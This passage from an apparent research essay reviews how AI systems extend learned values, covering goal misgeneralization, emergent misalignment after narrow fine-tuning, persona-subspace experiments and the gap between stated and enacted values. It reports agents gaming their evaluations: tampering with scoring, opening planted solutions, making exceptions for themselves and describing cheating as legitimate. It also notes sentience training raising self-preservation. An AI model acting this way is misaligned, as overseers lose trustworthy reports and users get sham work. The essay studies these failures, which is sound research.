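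The other objection is that these are really failures of capability. Hadshar gives the example of a network that learned to diagnose skin cancer from photographs in which a ruler often appeared beside malignant tumors. It seems fair to say either that the network competently pursued the goal of finding rulers or that it was bad at finding cancer.

The test in Shah and colleagues' definition is whether developers could quickly adjust the system to do the intended task. Gopher passes easily, since it could already add 6 and 2. So does the agent with the keys, which was already opening chests. CoinRun is less clear. The agent could probably have jumped to wherever the coin was, but if it couldn't detect coins, it was missing part of the skill as well as the goal. So CoinRun, the most famous example, is one of the weaker examples of a system that shares our concepts but pursues something else.

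None of this shows how common the problem is. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralization, so those examples provide little information about how likely it is in practice.

### Training on the cases that matter

Moving the coin in 2% of the CoinRun levels helped a good deal, but training may include even fewer cases that separate the goal from its proxy. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in one training maze out of 100, and each piece is worth 1 point. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 point in that maze, so its average score is still at least 0.99 out of 1. Training based on average score may not correct a habit that lowers the score so little.

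Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a general version of this. If the cases that distinguish the proxy are no more common than the shortfall that training tolerates, an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere can count as good enough. They propose training on regret instead. An agent's regret in a level is the best reward that any agent could expect there, minus the reward this agent can expect:

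G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here π is the agent's way of acting, θ is the level, V is the expected reward, and the maximum is over every possible way of acting π′. A mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there, but a regret of up to 1 when it isn't. A second program looks for the levels with the most regret and trains the agent on them more often. It keeps choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to go for the cheese. The researchers prove that if training keeps the worst possible regret below a small amount ε, the agent will come within ε of the best possible result on any mixture of levels from the game.

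The experiments used three maze games. In versions of cheese in the corner and keys and chests, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy made up about 10% of the total. In the third game, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough. With cheese in the corner, every method based on regret succeeded at 1%. The most advanced method succeeded in all three games at every share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

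That method had an advantage, though, because it used a program written for each game to calculate the best possible reward. In keys and chests, a version that had to estimate the best reward from the agent's own experience did worse than ordinary training. When the training levels contained no distinguishing cases, the method could work only if it could create them by editing other levels.

This remedy changes the examples the agent learns from and leaves its concepts and inductive biases alone. It also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare cases that matter most, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge may not be true in practice. For example, the reward would be wrong if raters mistook agreeableness for sincerity.

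*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests another approach for agents that set their own intermediate targets, in which a separate part of the agent learns to judge those targets and reject unsuitable ones. This should help with targets the agent can't reach, but it could reach both the coin and the wall.

Human-like concepts may be more useful in whoever supervises the training. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) showed GPT-4 some of the mouse's routes and asked how its training might go wrong. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the mouse couldn't tell the cheese from the cheese's location. GPT-4 could solve only 10% of the mazes itself, but it correctly judged whether a route reached the cheese 77% of the time. They then trained the mouse further, using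 GPT-4's preferences between routes as a reward. The mouse found the cheese in new places more often in seven of the ten versions of the game. But it did no better when the cheese had hardly moved from the corner during training, even though GPT-4 correctly treated the cheese as the goal.

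## How language models extend values learned from narrow training

The mouse that ran to the corner of its maze had no concepts before training. A language model has already learned from human writing what people call honest, cruel or careless, so it is a better test of whether human-like concepts shape how values spread. Researchers can fine-tune such a model on a few hundred or a few thousand examples from one narrow field, then ask it about something else. If the examples teach it a bad habit, they don't determine whether it should keep the habit to that field or behave badly everywhere.

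### Insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but also began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow, flawed data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had selected, and 6% on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance.

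*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the controls. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on nearly identical insecure code that the user requested for a security class. So the code alone can't explain the change. People would also distinguish between an assistant that carelessly or maliciously hides a flaw in a stranger's program and one that helps a teacher by writing a flawed program on request.

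Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the main experiment with four models and scored their alignment from 0 to 100. Training on insecure code lowered GPT-4.1's average from 93 to 42 and GPT-4o's from 93 to 68, while training on secure code lowered neither. Two Qwen models lost more than 30 points after training on insecure code and 5 to 11 points after training on secure code.

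But the educational control doesn't always work. When Nadaf trained a 14-billion-parameter model on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. A model of that size may not distinguish the two datasets strongly enough to affect its answers.

### Learning what kind of author is writing

According to the leading explanation, language models learn to imitate many characters because they learn from text that people wrote. Somebody who is reckless about one thing is often reckless about others, so a model can predict a text better if it represents what kind of person wrote it. Each of these characters, or personas, is a consistent pattern of behavior that a short description such as "unsafe" or "sycophantic" can capture. Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah proposed in 2026 that later training selects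 one of them, the helpful assistant, and adjusts it. On their account, the examples of insecure code are evidence that the assistant is a different character.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 999 that the assistant it is imitating is malicious. A malicious assistant would slip a flaw into half of its programs, and a well-meaning one into 1% of them. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so two of them raise the odds to about 2.5 to 1. But if a teacher has asked for the flaws, both kinds of assistant would supply them almost every time, so the odds hardly change. On this account, fine-tuning has much the same effect, though it doesn't literally do this calculation. The change in the model's behavior is broad because a malicious assistant would be malicious about everything.

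*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers reduced emergent misalignment by rewriting the training prompts to ask openly for the bad behavior. This is what one would expect if a requested act reveals less about character than an unrequested one. Other research suggests that such remedies can hide the problem instead of removing it, since the models still misbehave when a prompt resembles their training.

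The main alternative explanation is that the broad generalization is an accident of training. Changes that help a model write insecure code may happen to affect its unrelated behavior too, without any representation of character connecting the two.

### Removing and adding a persona

Nadaf tested the two explanations in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by looking for the character before any bad training. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Because the answer's wording was identical, any difference in the model's internal activity came from the description of the speaker. For each of four fields, including code and sports, Nadaf kept the four directions, out of 5,120, that captured most of this difference. These sets of directions, or persona subspaces, overlapped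 across fields more than 600 times as much as random ones would.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice, after which 27.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When Nadaf removed the shared persona subspace from the model's activity throughout the fine-tuning, the rate was 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size instead gave a rate of 27.5%. Nadaf also added the persona to the activity of the original model, which had received no bad training. As the strength of the added persona increased, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 45.4%, while at least 98% of responses remained coherent. Adding a random direction at the same strength did not produce this increase.

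This is strong evidence that, in this model, the effects of training on bad advice spread through a distinction between reckless and careful speakers that the model could already make. Three models that other researchers had trained separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice had also shifted in nearly the same direction (a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes). The carry-over inference assumes that the same biases govern concepts and values, and these results support that assumption better than any result from the simple games.

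Nadaf's results have important limits, though. Removing the subspace also stopped the model from giving bad advice in the field it was being trained on, so Nadaf may have removed its ability to represent a bad character at all. When Nadaf waited until after fine-tuning to remove the subspace, about a third of the misalignment disappeared. Nadaf also extracted the subspace from a model that had already been through assistant training, so the experiment doesn't establish that the persona came from human writing.

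Nadaf also measured how far the first step of training pushed the model towards misaligned answers. Insecure code pushed it further than the same code with an educational purpose, but the difference was only about 7% of the push that both had in common. Harmless chat pushed it further than insecure code did. The apparent intention behind the code had a consistent effect, but a small one compared with the effect common to all kinds of training text.

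### Whether the characters themselves break down

Costa and Vicente argue that harmful fine-tuning both shifts a model towards a bad character and damages its ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. They call this damage persona-model collapse. They had their four models play 100 people, such as a senior tour guide who specializes in Himalayan flora, and answer a moral questionnaire as each one. The questionnaire had 30 items rated from 0 to 5, and the models answered every item ten times.

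After training on insecure code, the models chose extreme ratings much more often. In GPT-4o, the share of 0s and 5s rose from 19% to 73%, compared with 48% after secure code. Its repeated ratings also became less consistent, differing by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 combinations of character and question, compared with two after secure code and none in the original model. The four models did about as well as before on a test of general knowledge, so they hadn't simply become incompetent.

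A villain's character doesn't explain these answers very well. When Costa and Vicente asked the original models to play toxic characters, the models' ratings for care and fairness dropped. But the models trained on insecure code mostly kept those ratings high when they weren't asked to play a character.

But collapse alone would not explain why adding one direction to an undamaged model produces coherent bad advice. Much of the instability also appeared after training on secure code, which is harmless. By Costa and Vicente's measure, the consistency of repeated answers fell by an average of 60% after secure code and 75% after insecure code. They accept that a shift of character and collapse may happen together. That seems the most likely answer, with the shift causing the harmful advice and collapse causing the erratic role-playing.

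This difference matters when we ask whether human-like generalization carries over to values. A model that shifts towards a reckless character is extending a trait to new situations, and we can compare how it does so with how people would. Losing the ability to keep characters apart is closer to capability misgeneralization.

### Predicting how far a trait spreads

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that traits spread across fields in a surprisingly regular pattern. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or to agree with whatever users said about law or medicine. In one training example, the assistant tells a novice skateboarder to start with big stair sets and skip protective gear. The researchers then compared how often each model showed the trait in its training field and in others, such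 as cooking or home repairs.

Percentages don't give a straight line, but a standard transformation does. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has a share p of the curve to its left. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −0.84 for 20%. The relation is

Φ⁻¹(rate in a new field) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained field)

where α and β are constants for a given pair of fields. Statisticians call Φ⁻¹ the probit function, so this is a probit-linear relation.

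When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers of models on unsafe medical advice, the slope β for home repairs was 0.63. Suppose such a model gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions and 20% of home repair questions. A stronger dose of the same training raises the medical rate to 84%, an increase of 1 on the transformed scale. The value for home repairs should then rise by 0.63, from −0.84 to −0.21, or about 42% unsafe answers. When they trained only the last three layers, the slope was 0.37, and the same calculation gives about 32%.

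Sycophancy spread more easily. Its lines had α near 0 and β near 1, so a model that wrongly agrees with 84% of users about the law should also wrongly agree with about 84% of users who ask about money.

For each of 14 pairs of fields, a single line fitted to all five models explained at least 90% of the variation. Predicting the behavior of a model left out of the fit was harder. The line then explained a median of 67% of the variation for unsafe advice and 94% for sycophancy, with a typical error of about ten percentage points for both. In seven of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the line did worse than guessing the new model's average. The line is therefore useful for summarizing how a trait spreads, but it can't yet reliably predict how a new model will behave.

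The rates depend a good deal on the judge's instructions. The judge rated 25.4% of the same half a million answers as unsafe under one set of instructions and 4.3% under another, though the rates fell roughly on a line in both cases.

Most of the usual training choices, such as training longer or limiting the size of the changes, had little effect on how much a trait spread relative to how well the model learned it. They reduced the spread mainly by teaching the trait less well. For unsafe advice, changing which layers were trained did alter this relationship. In pairs of models with similar rates of unsafe answers in the trained field, training the last three layers instead of the first three reduced unsafe answers elsewhere by a median of 28 percentage points when both models had learned the trait well. Across all pairs, including many models that had barely learned the trait, the median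 reduction was only 2 points. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference.

Both sides of the dispute over carry-over can cite these results. The five models came from different developers, and one had quite a different design, yet their traits spread at similar rates. That suggests a common cause, and human writing is the obvious candidate. But the effect of layers is hard to explain if concepts determine how values spread. Two copies of one model start with identical concepts, train on the same bad medical advice and end up giving it equally often, yet one gives much more dangerous advice about home repairs.

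A trait can also fail to carry over fully to a different kind of task. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise* describes models that had learned one of 11 personas in conversation. They kept the persona in new conversations but expressed it more weakly when working as agents that use software tools.

### From economics to everything else

Unsafe medical advice is obviously bad, so it isn't very surprising that a model treats it as a sign of bad character. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used material that few people would object to. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions, answered in dry, factually defensible academic prose. One version of the answers favored free markets and low spending, and another leaned left.

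Each version shifted the model's views in the expected direction on topics that the data never mentioned, such as criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. Graham and colleagues call this ideological generalization. The shifts extended to vacations and food, but barely to questions like whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing. Fifty answers about workplace policy, written in the style of a human-resources consultant, shifted the model left about 90% as far as the left-leaning economics data had.

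Some of the trained models gave more extreme answers than the original model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the right-leaning economics model scored 0.28 for extremity on prompts that probed hard-right views, compared with 0.09 for the original. The left-leaning economics model scored 0.37 on hard-left prompts, compared with 0.11. Many of those prompts invited extreme answers, so the researchers also asked neutral questions about what the model thought of various groups of people. The original model never gave an extreme answer to these questions, but the right-leaning economics model did so 28% of the time, and a model trained on 100 conservative-flavored answers about music did so 51% of the time.

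To find out how much of this the original model would have inferred without fine-tuning, the researchers put five of the training examples in its prompt. Its economic answers shifted almost as far as they had with fine-tuning. Its views on other subjects tended to move in the same direction as with fine-tuning, but usually much less. The model already associated economic views with social ones, and fine-tuning made those associations affect its answers much more strongly.

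These associations are recognizable, since people with right-wing views on tax often have right-wing views on crime, though plenty of people are right-wing on one and liberal on the other. But unlike human conservatives, the models trained on right-leaning answers also became more likely to choose a right turn at a fork in the road and to prefer starboard to port, while those trained on left-leaning answers preferred the left. Part of what spread seems to have been an association with the word "right", not a political outlook.

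The effect was considerably smaller in another model, Gemma-3. Adding an equal amount of ordinary assistant data to the economics answers also reduced the effect. With the added data, the left-leaning version of GPT-4.1 kept about half of its shift and still differed from the original model on all ten ideological topics, while the right-leaning version differed clearly on only two.

### Saying what the model doesn't believe

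Training a model on wrong answers can make it give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, even when the errors are too trivial to harm anyone. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports that were wrong to different degrees. A mildly wrong answer might place the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and a very wrong one might have it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. The model gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated questions after training on the mildest mathematical errors, and to more than 60% after training on the worst.

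The researchers think this happens because the model doesn't believe what it has learned to say. After fine-tuning, it gave wrong answers in its own words but still assigned higher probabilities to the correct answers in a multiple-choice test.

They examined this more closely by changing one fact at a time. For each of 12 facts from recent news, they generated false training answers in two ways. In the first, they instructed a model to assert the false version and never admit it was false. In the second, they described a world in which the false version was true and told the model that it knew this. They then fine-tuned on only the questions and answers, without the instructions. The second method produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

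Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also used a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether the model represents a statement as true. Among models trained with the first method, those that still represented the original fact as true were the most misaligned (a correlation of 0.96, apart from one outlier about Pluto).

People similarly distinguish a liar from someone who is honestly mistaken, and they trust the liar less on other subjects. If the researchers are right, language models extend the trait of dishonesty in a rather human way. But the evidence is a correlation across about a dozen facts, and the two sets of answers differed in wording as well as in how strongly the model came to believe them.

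Another of their findings is a problem for the simplest version of the persona account. They measured how strongly each set of training answers activated directions in the model for traits such as dishonesty and manipulativeness. Both sets scored higher than true answers but about the same as each other, even though one caused more misalignment, so this measure doesn't explain the difference. A content filter that caught most openly harmful data flagged at most 2.2% of any of these sets.

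### Whether people would extend values this way

Models trained to give bad medical advice became reckless about other things, and models trained on one-sided economics became one-sided about politics. The bad advice could have spread in countless other ways, such as only to questions that contain a number or only to questions of a certain length. Nadaf found the relevant directions by describing characters in plain English. These results favor the weak form of the carry-over inference, that human-like concepts make human-like values more likely, because the concepts do seem to shape how the values spread.

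Language models also extend values from material that nobody meant as a moral lesson, and they extend them further than most people would, which counts against the idea that they generalize values as humans do. A programmer who writes sloppy code for a year, for example, doesn't usually come to admire dictators. *Innocuous-Seeming Data* cites a study in which training on preferences for sports teams changed a model's political beliefs, and *A case for model persona research* mentions models that became malicious after fine-tuning on unpopular aesthetic preferences.

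Hunter and colleagues came closest to measuring whether training a model to show one trait also brings out the traits that go with it in people. They trained three models to show each of 24 traits, such as cooperation, narcissism or claiming to be sentient, and measured the effect on the other 23. They then matched the traits to ones that psychologists have studied and had Claude Opus 5.5 estimate from that research how strongly each pair goes together in people. The correlation between these estimates and the side effects was only 0.32, rising to 0.41 for the pairs with the strongest connection in people. The side effects of the same training in the other two models predicted a model's side effects much better, with a correlation of 0.71.

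Some of the failures were worrying. Cooperative people tend to be agreeable, but training on cooperation made the models less agreeable and less caring towards users, and more willing to help with harmful requests. Training them to claim sentience made them more inclined towards self-preservation. Yet Hunter and colleagues also found three groups of related traits that resembled those found in human psychology. Narcissism rose and fell with power-seeking and risk-taking, caring and agreeableness moved in the opposite direction from spite and punitiveness, and honesty went with cooperation and rule-based ethics.

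Much of the change also had little to do with which trait they trained. The average side effects of training on other traits had a correlation of 0.58 with the observed changes. In one model, this general drift was largely towards the version before assistant training, as if almost any fine-tuning partly undid that training. Drift of this kind can't explain most emergent misalignment, because harmless data has much less effect. When Nadaf trained a model on bad data from four fields, 26.9% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 1.0% after training on a similar mixture of harmless data.

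Hunter and colleagues' comparison is indirect, because correlations between people don't show what happens when one person changes. Cooperative people may generally be agreeable because of how they grew up, and teaching an adult to cooperate might not make her more agreeable. None of the experiments described here gave people the same training as the models and then tested their values, so the claim that values spread further in models than they would in people rests on ordinary experience.

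Researchers could at least test whether models understand character as people do. They could show people the insecure code, with and without the request for a security class, and ask how its author would probably answer the questions that Betley's team used. They could also show people the economics answers and ask how the person who wrote them would probably answer questions about crime. If people's guesses matched the fine-tuned models' answers, the models would be generalizing the traits as people do. But people who conclude that an author is malicious don't normally become malicious themselves, whereas fine-tuning seems to turn a similar conclusion into the model's own behavior. A model could therefore understand character as people do and still acquire values from its training that a person with the same understanding would reject.

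## Whether models act on the values they can recognize

A model can act against its moral judgment only if it has one, and language models generally do on familiar questions. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they reproduce people's average answers to classic moral dilemmas, but they are more rigid than people on tests of flexibility and moral common sense. Their answers also change with the wording of a question and lean towards Western, English-speaking views.

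Matching people's average judgment is a fairly weak form of agreement. In the Moral Machine study, about three in four choices favored the young, so a model that always spared the young would agree with the majority but be more absolute than people are. A close match on one set of scenarios can also hide mistakes that appear when a few words change, as with the campaigns to release rightfully and wrongfully convicted prisoners. Still, models judge ordinary cases well enough for researchers to ask whether they act on those judgments, and *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that the gap between judgment and action widens sharply when models work as agents.

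### Stated values and chosen actions

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) tested seven models on 56 values, such as loyalty, creativity and social power. They placed each value in 132 settings, each combining a country with a topic, such as health in Nigeria. They first asked each model whether it agreed with the value in that setting. Separately, they asked it to choose between two descriptions of actions, one that expressed the value and one that rejected it.

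The two answers conflicted in 14% to 19% of the 7,392 cases. Shen and colleagues call the gap substantial, partly because the F1 score, a second measure, ranged from 0.179 to 0.564 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But this score depends on the minority of values that models rejected, so it is low even when most answers agree. The models' answers conflicted much less often than the 37.5% expected from a model that rejected a quarter of the values in each test at random.

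Some of the conflicts aren't very damning either. One model endorsed loyalty but chose to publicly criticize members of its religious group when it disagreed with them, which plenty of loyal people also do.

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) compares two rankings of 16 values, one based on what a model said it preferred and the other on what it chose in risky dilemmas. The correlation between them was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With only 16 values, a correlation weaker than about 0.5 in either direction could plausibly be due to chance, so these results suggest that the rankings were unrelated, not that the models did the opposite of what they said.

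In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) used the same dilemmas to test 24 models and varied the answers the models could give. When Llama-3.1-405B had to pick one of two values, the correlation between its rankings was about 0.2. When it could also say that the values were equal or that "it depends", the correlation rose to about 0.7. When stating its preferences, every model gave one of these neutral answers at least 48% of the time. Forced choices had apparently made the models rank values between which they had no settled preference.

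When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because those models rarely chose a side. Much of the apparent conflict between the values models state and the choices they make therefore depends on how researchers ask the questions.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) raises another objection, that a model's choice has no consequences in most such studies, so it made 20 models perform the tasks they chose. The models had similar preferences, including one for explaining concepts, but that is little evidence of how a model behaves when honesty would put it at a disadvantage.

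### One model as judge and agent

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, gave the same model each moral choice twice, once to act on and once to judge. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital's administration office. The average emergency-room wait was 38 minutes, and the hospital will get a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's, if the figure is below 30. In one conversation, the model was told that it was Dana and could report 38 minutes, adjust the records and report 29, or ask for an extension. In another, it read the same facts about Dana and judged which option was right. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, consistently judged that Dana should report the true figure, but it reported 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts when acting as Dana.

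Acting and judging might differ a little even with nothing at stake, because the wording differs and the model reasoned before judging but not before acting. Each scenario therefore had a twin without the temptation. The effect of temptation on the gap is

E = (a − j) − (a′ − j′)

where a is the probability of the wrong option when the model acts, j is the probability when it judges, and a′ and j′ are the same probabilities in the twin. For OLMo, on 136 scenarios where temptation seemed to affect it, the averages were 0.44, 0.26, 0.28 and 0.16. That gives 0.18 − 0.12, or about 0.05 before rounding.

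By a simpler count, OLMo usually did what it had judged wrong in 19% of these scenarios, compared with 10% of the twins. Reblitz-Richardson selected the scenarios by how OLMo had acted, so 19% isn't its general rate. The gap doesn't seem to come from indecision. In the scenarios where OLMo gave the same judgment under four different wordings, E was higher, at 0.079.

### Agents that cheat

The conflict can be much plainer on longer tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests in which OpenAI's o3 had to write software or do AI research. Instead of doing the work, o3 sometimes tampered with how it was scored, a kind of cheating called reward hacking. After o3 made one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fit the user's intention, and it said no every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its cheating was what the user wanted, so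 it wasn't just giving the answer that the question seemed to invite.

o3 cheated in only 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often on another set, where it could see exactly how its work would be scored. Telling it not to cheat barely helped. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from a nonprofit that works on AI risk, gives the rates for one task as 80% with the original instructions and 95% when they asked for methods the designer had probably intended. With 20 runs each, that is a difference of three runs, so the request may not have made things worse, but it clearly didn't solve the problem.

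METR had also paid people to do its tasks, with more money for higher scores, and knew of only one case of a person cheating the way o3 did. People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

Newer models still cheat, and some do so very often. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, gave nine agents assignments that clearly called for honest work, along with a planted clue that led to a way of cheating. Noticing the clue didn't count as cheating, but acting on it did. Average scores across ten kinds of task ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. (One of the ten measured how far a model shifted its forecasts to suit the user, so the averages aren't exactly rates of cheating.)

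In one run, an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, clearly acted against its own stated judgment. It had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its abilities. After seven designs failed, it found a colleague's submission. It wrote that it shouldn't look, because using someone else's work would misrepresent what it could do, but it opened the file in its next step.

But models don't always admit that they have done wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it monitored for cheating tried to cheat at least sometimes. When asked afterwards, the models described their conduct as wrong less than half the time. AISI thinks some of them may have misunderstood the rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden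 actions and then took them, while Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found that models gave written reasons in 72% of cheating episodes, which suggests that they often treat a shortcut as legitimate problem-solving.

So part of the gap may come from how models judge their own actions. A model may call a shortcut cheating when someone else takes it but resourcefulness when it does the same, as people often do. This can't explain o3's ten answers or the protein designer's note to itself.

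### Why recognition may not be enough

A model might do what it recognizes as wrong because the value has no influence on its choices, just as a person can describe a foreign custom without following it. The value might also influence its choices, but less than the drive to finish the task does. Or the value might guide the model in conversation, where developers taught it, but not when the model is using tools to achieve a score.

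METR leans towards the last of these. Its tests probably resemble the training that rewards models for high scores more than the training that teaches them to respect people's instructions. Phan and colleagues offer some support for this. They ran the same tasks with different harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated 42% of the time with its developer's own harness and 97% with a general one. GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed, at 52% and 49%.

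Tests that increase the pressure on models provide evidence that a drive to finish outweighs the value. In *Crumbling Under Pressure*, Sehwag and Siegel (2025) tested agents that could use a safe method that kept failing or a harmful one that worked. On average, the agents chose the harmful method 18.6% of the time without pressure and 46.9% under pressure. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* similarly found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions.

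Yet Sehwag and Siegel also found that giving the harmful tool an innocent name raised o4-mini's use of it from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the model had the information that the consequences were the same. The model seems to have been avoiding words that sounded bad, since the name should have mattered less if the consequences had been restraining it.

Reminders also have very different effects on different models. Phan and colleagues added a sentence to their instructions and measured the average scores again:

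| Instructions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 46% | 37% | 75% |
| With a reminder to do its own work | 4% | 16% | 22% | 80% |
| With a reminder not to cheat | 3% | 13% | 17% | 59% |

A two-word instruction was nearly enough to overcome whatever drives GPT-6 Astra to finish its tasks. A model that doesn't value honesty could also obey an order, so this doesn't show that Astra valued honesty all along. Gemini 3.8 Flash looks more like o3, which largely ignored reminders, so one explanation may not fit every model.

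Asking a model to think, without telling it what to do, is a better test of whether a value has any influence. Reblitz-Richardson had OLMo and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reason about what was at stake before they acted. Both then chose the wrong option less often than after writing the same amount of text for a task unrelated to morality. But in scenarios where obeying a written rule would harm somebody who wasn't present, the same reasoning moved OLMo towards the rule. Llama moved towards asking the person in charge, and the effect was only about a seventh as large as before. The models' judgments did influence their actions, but those actions mostly reflected respect for the rule, with little sign of concern for the people a rule is supposed to protect.

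To separate the three explanations, researchers could offer one model the same temptation many times and vary three things independently:

- *How much cheating would hurt someone.* If the value has no influence, greater harm shouldn't reduce the cheating.
- *How hard the honest work is.* If the drive to finish outweighs the value, the model should behave well when the work is easy and cheat more as it gets harder, in conversation as well as with tools.
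- *Whether the choice comes up in conversation or during work with tools.* If the value is tied to conversation, the model should cheat more with tools even when the honest work is easy.

The first comparison should use kinds of harm that the model's training never penalized, because a model that had learned only that trainers penalize harmful shortcuts would also cheat less as the harm increased.

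### Similar concepts, different conduct

The security company Gray Swan has published its own comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives reward hacking rates across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, followed by 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. The rate was 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, while several models with downloadable weights were among the worst.

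CheatBench also tested three of these models, and all three had higher rates there: 11% for Opus 5.5, 75% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 78% for Grok 4.7. The rates depend on the test, but Opus 5.5 had a far lower rate than the other two on both.

Differences in concepts seem unlikely to explain a spread from 0.8% to 62.8%. Nobody has measured how well each of these models understands cheating, but all of them learned from huge amounts of human writing. Liu and colleagues also found that the four models they examined represented the relations between values in largely the same way. General ability doesn't seem to explain the spread either, since AISI found no clear trend between capability and cheating. AISI concluded that training techniques matter a good deal.

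Gray Swan also points to training. The company, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, explains that a model rewarded whenever its work passes a check may learn to get past the check without doing the work. In *Steering RL Training*, a small model earned reward for solving programming problems, but could also earn it by tampering with the test of its solutions. After only 80 to 100 steps of training, it tampered 79% of the time, though it presumably understood cheating about as well as it had at the start.

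Reblitz-Richardson made a more controlled comparison between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu 3, which Meta and the research institute Ai2 trained in different ways from the same pretrained network. Across 586 scenarios, temptation widened the gap between acting and judging by 2.8 percentage points in Meta's model and by 0.1 in Ai2's, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect and the models are small, but both models started with the same concepts, and temptation detectably widened the gap only in Meta's.

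These comparisons count heavily against the strong form of the carry-over inference. They count less against the weak form, because human-like concepts could still make it easier to train a model not to cheat. If developers penalized cheating on some tasks and the model then behaved honestly on quite different ones, its concept of cheating would be a natural explanation. Low scores alone don't show this, because the developers may have trained on similar scenarios, and METR warns that penalizing the cheating people detect can teach a model to cheat in ways they miss.

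The results for Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that its honesty has spread widely but unevenly. Phan and colleagues never caught it cheating in five of their ten kinds of task, including creative writing and work for clients. On mathematics research problems, however, it opened a planted proof in 62% of runs. One version of the task called for independent work, and the other tested the model's own abilities. Perhaps it treated the proof as background reading, since mathematicians often read one another's work, but most people who understood why they shouldn't read a rival candidate's story would see why they shouldn't read the proof either.

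## How closely an AI's extension of its goals must match ours

A system's purpose and power determine whether honesty as uneven as Claude Opus 5.5's is good enough. Some researchers think almost any difference from human values would be fatal in a powerful enough system.

### A future without boredom

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future without a detailed inheritance from human morals would contain "almost nothing of worth". His best-known example is a mind that has nearly all our values but not our dislike of repetition. It might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another mind might value the feelings people enjoy but not what those feelings are about, so that it feels as if it has helped a friend without helping anyone.

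Yudkowsky claims that more than one omission would be this damaging, but not that every omission would. He would be happy with a future unlike the present, even a galaxy full of beings he couldn't understand, as long as their lives were worth living.

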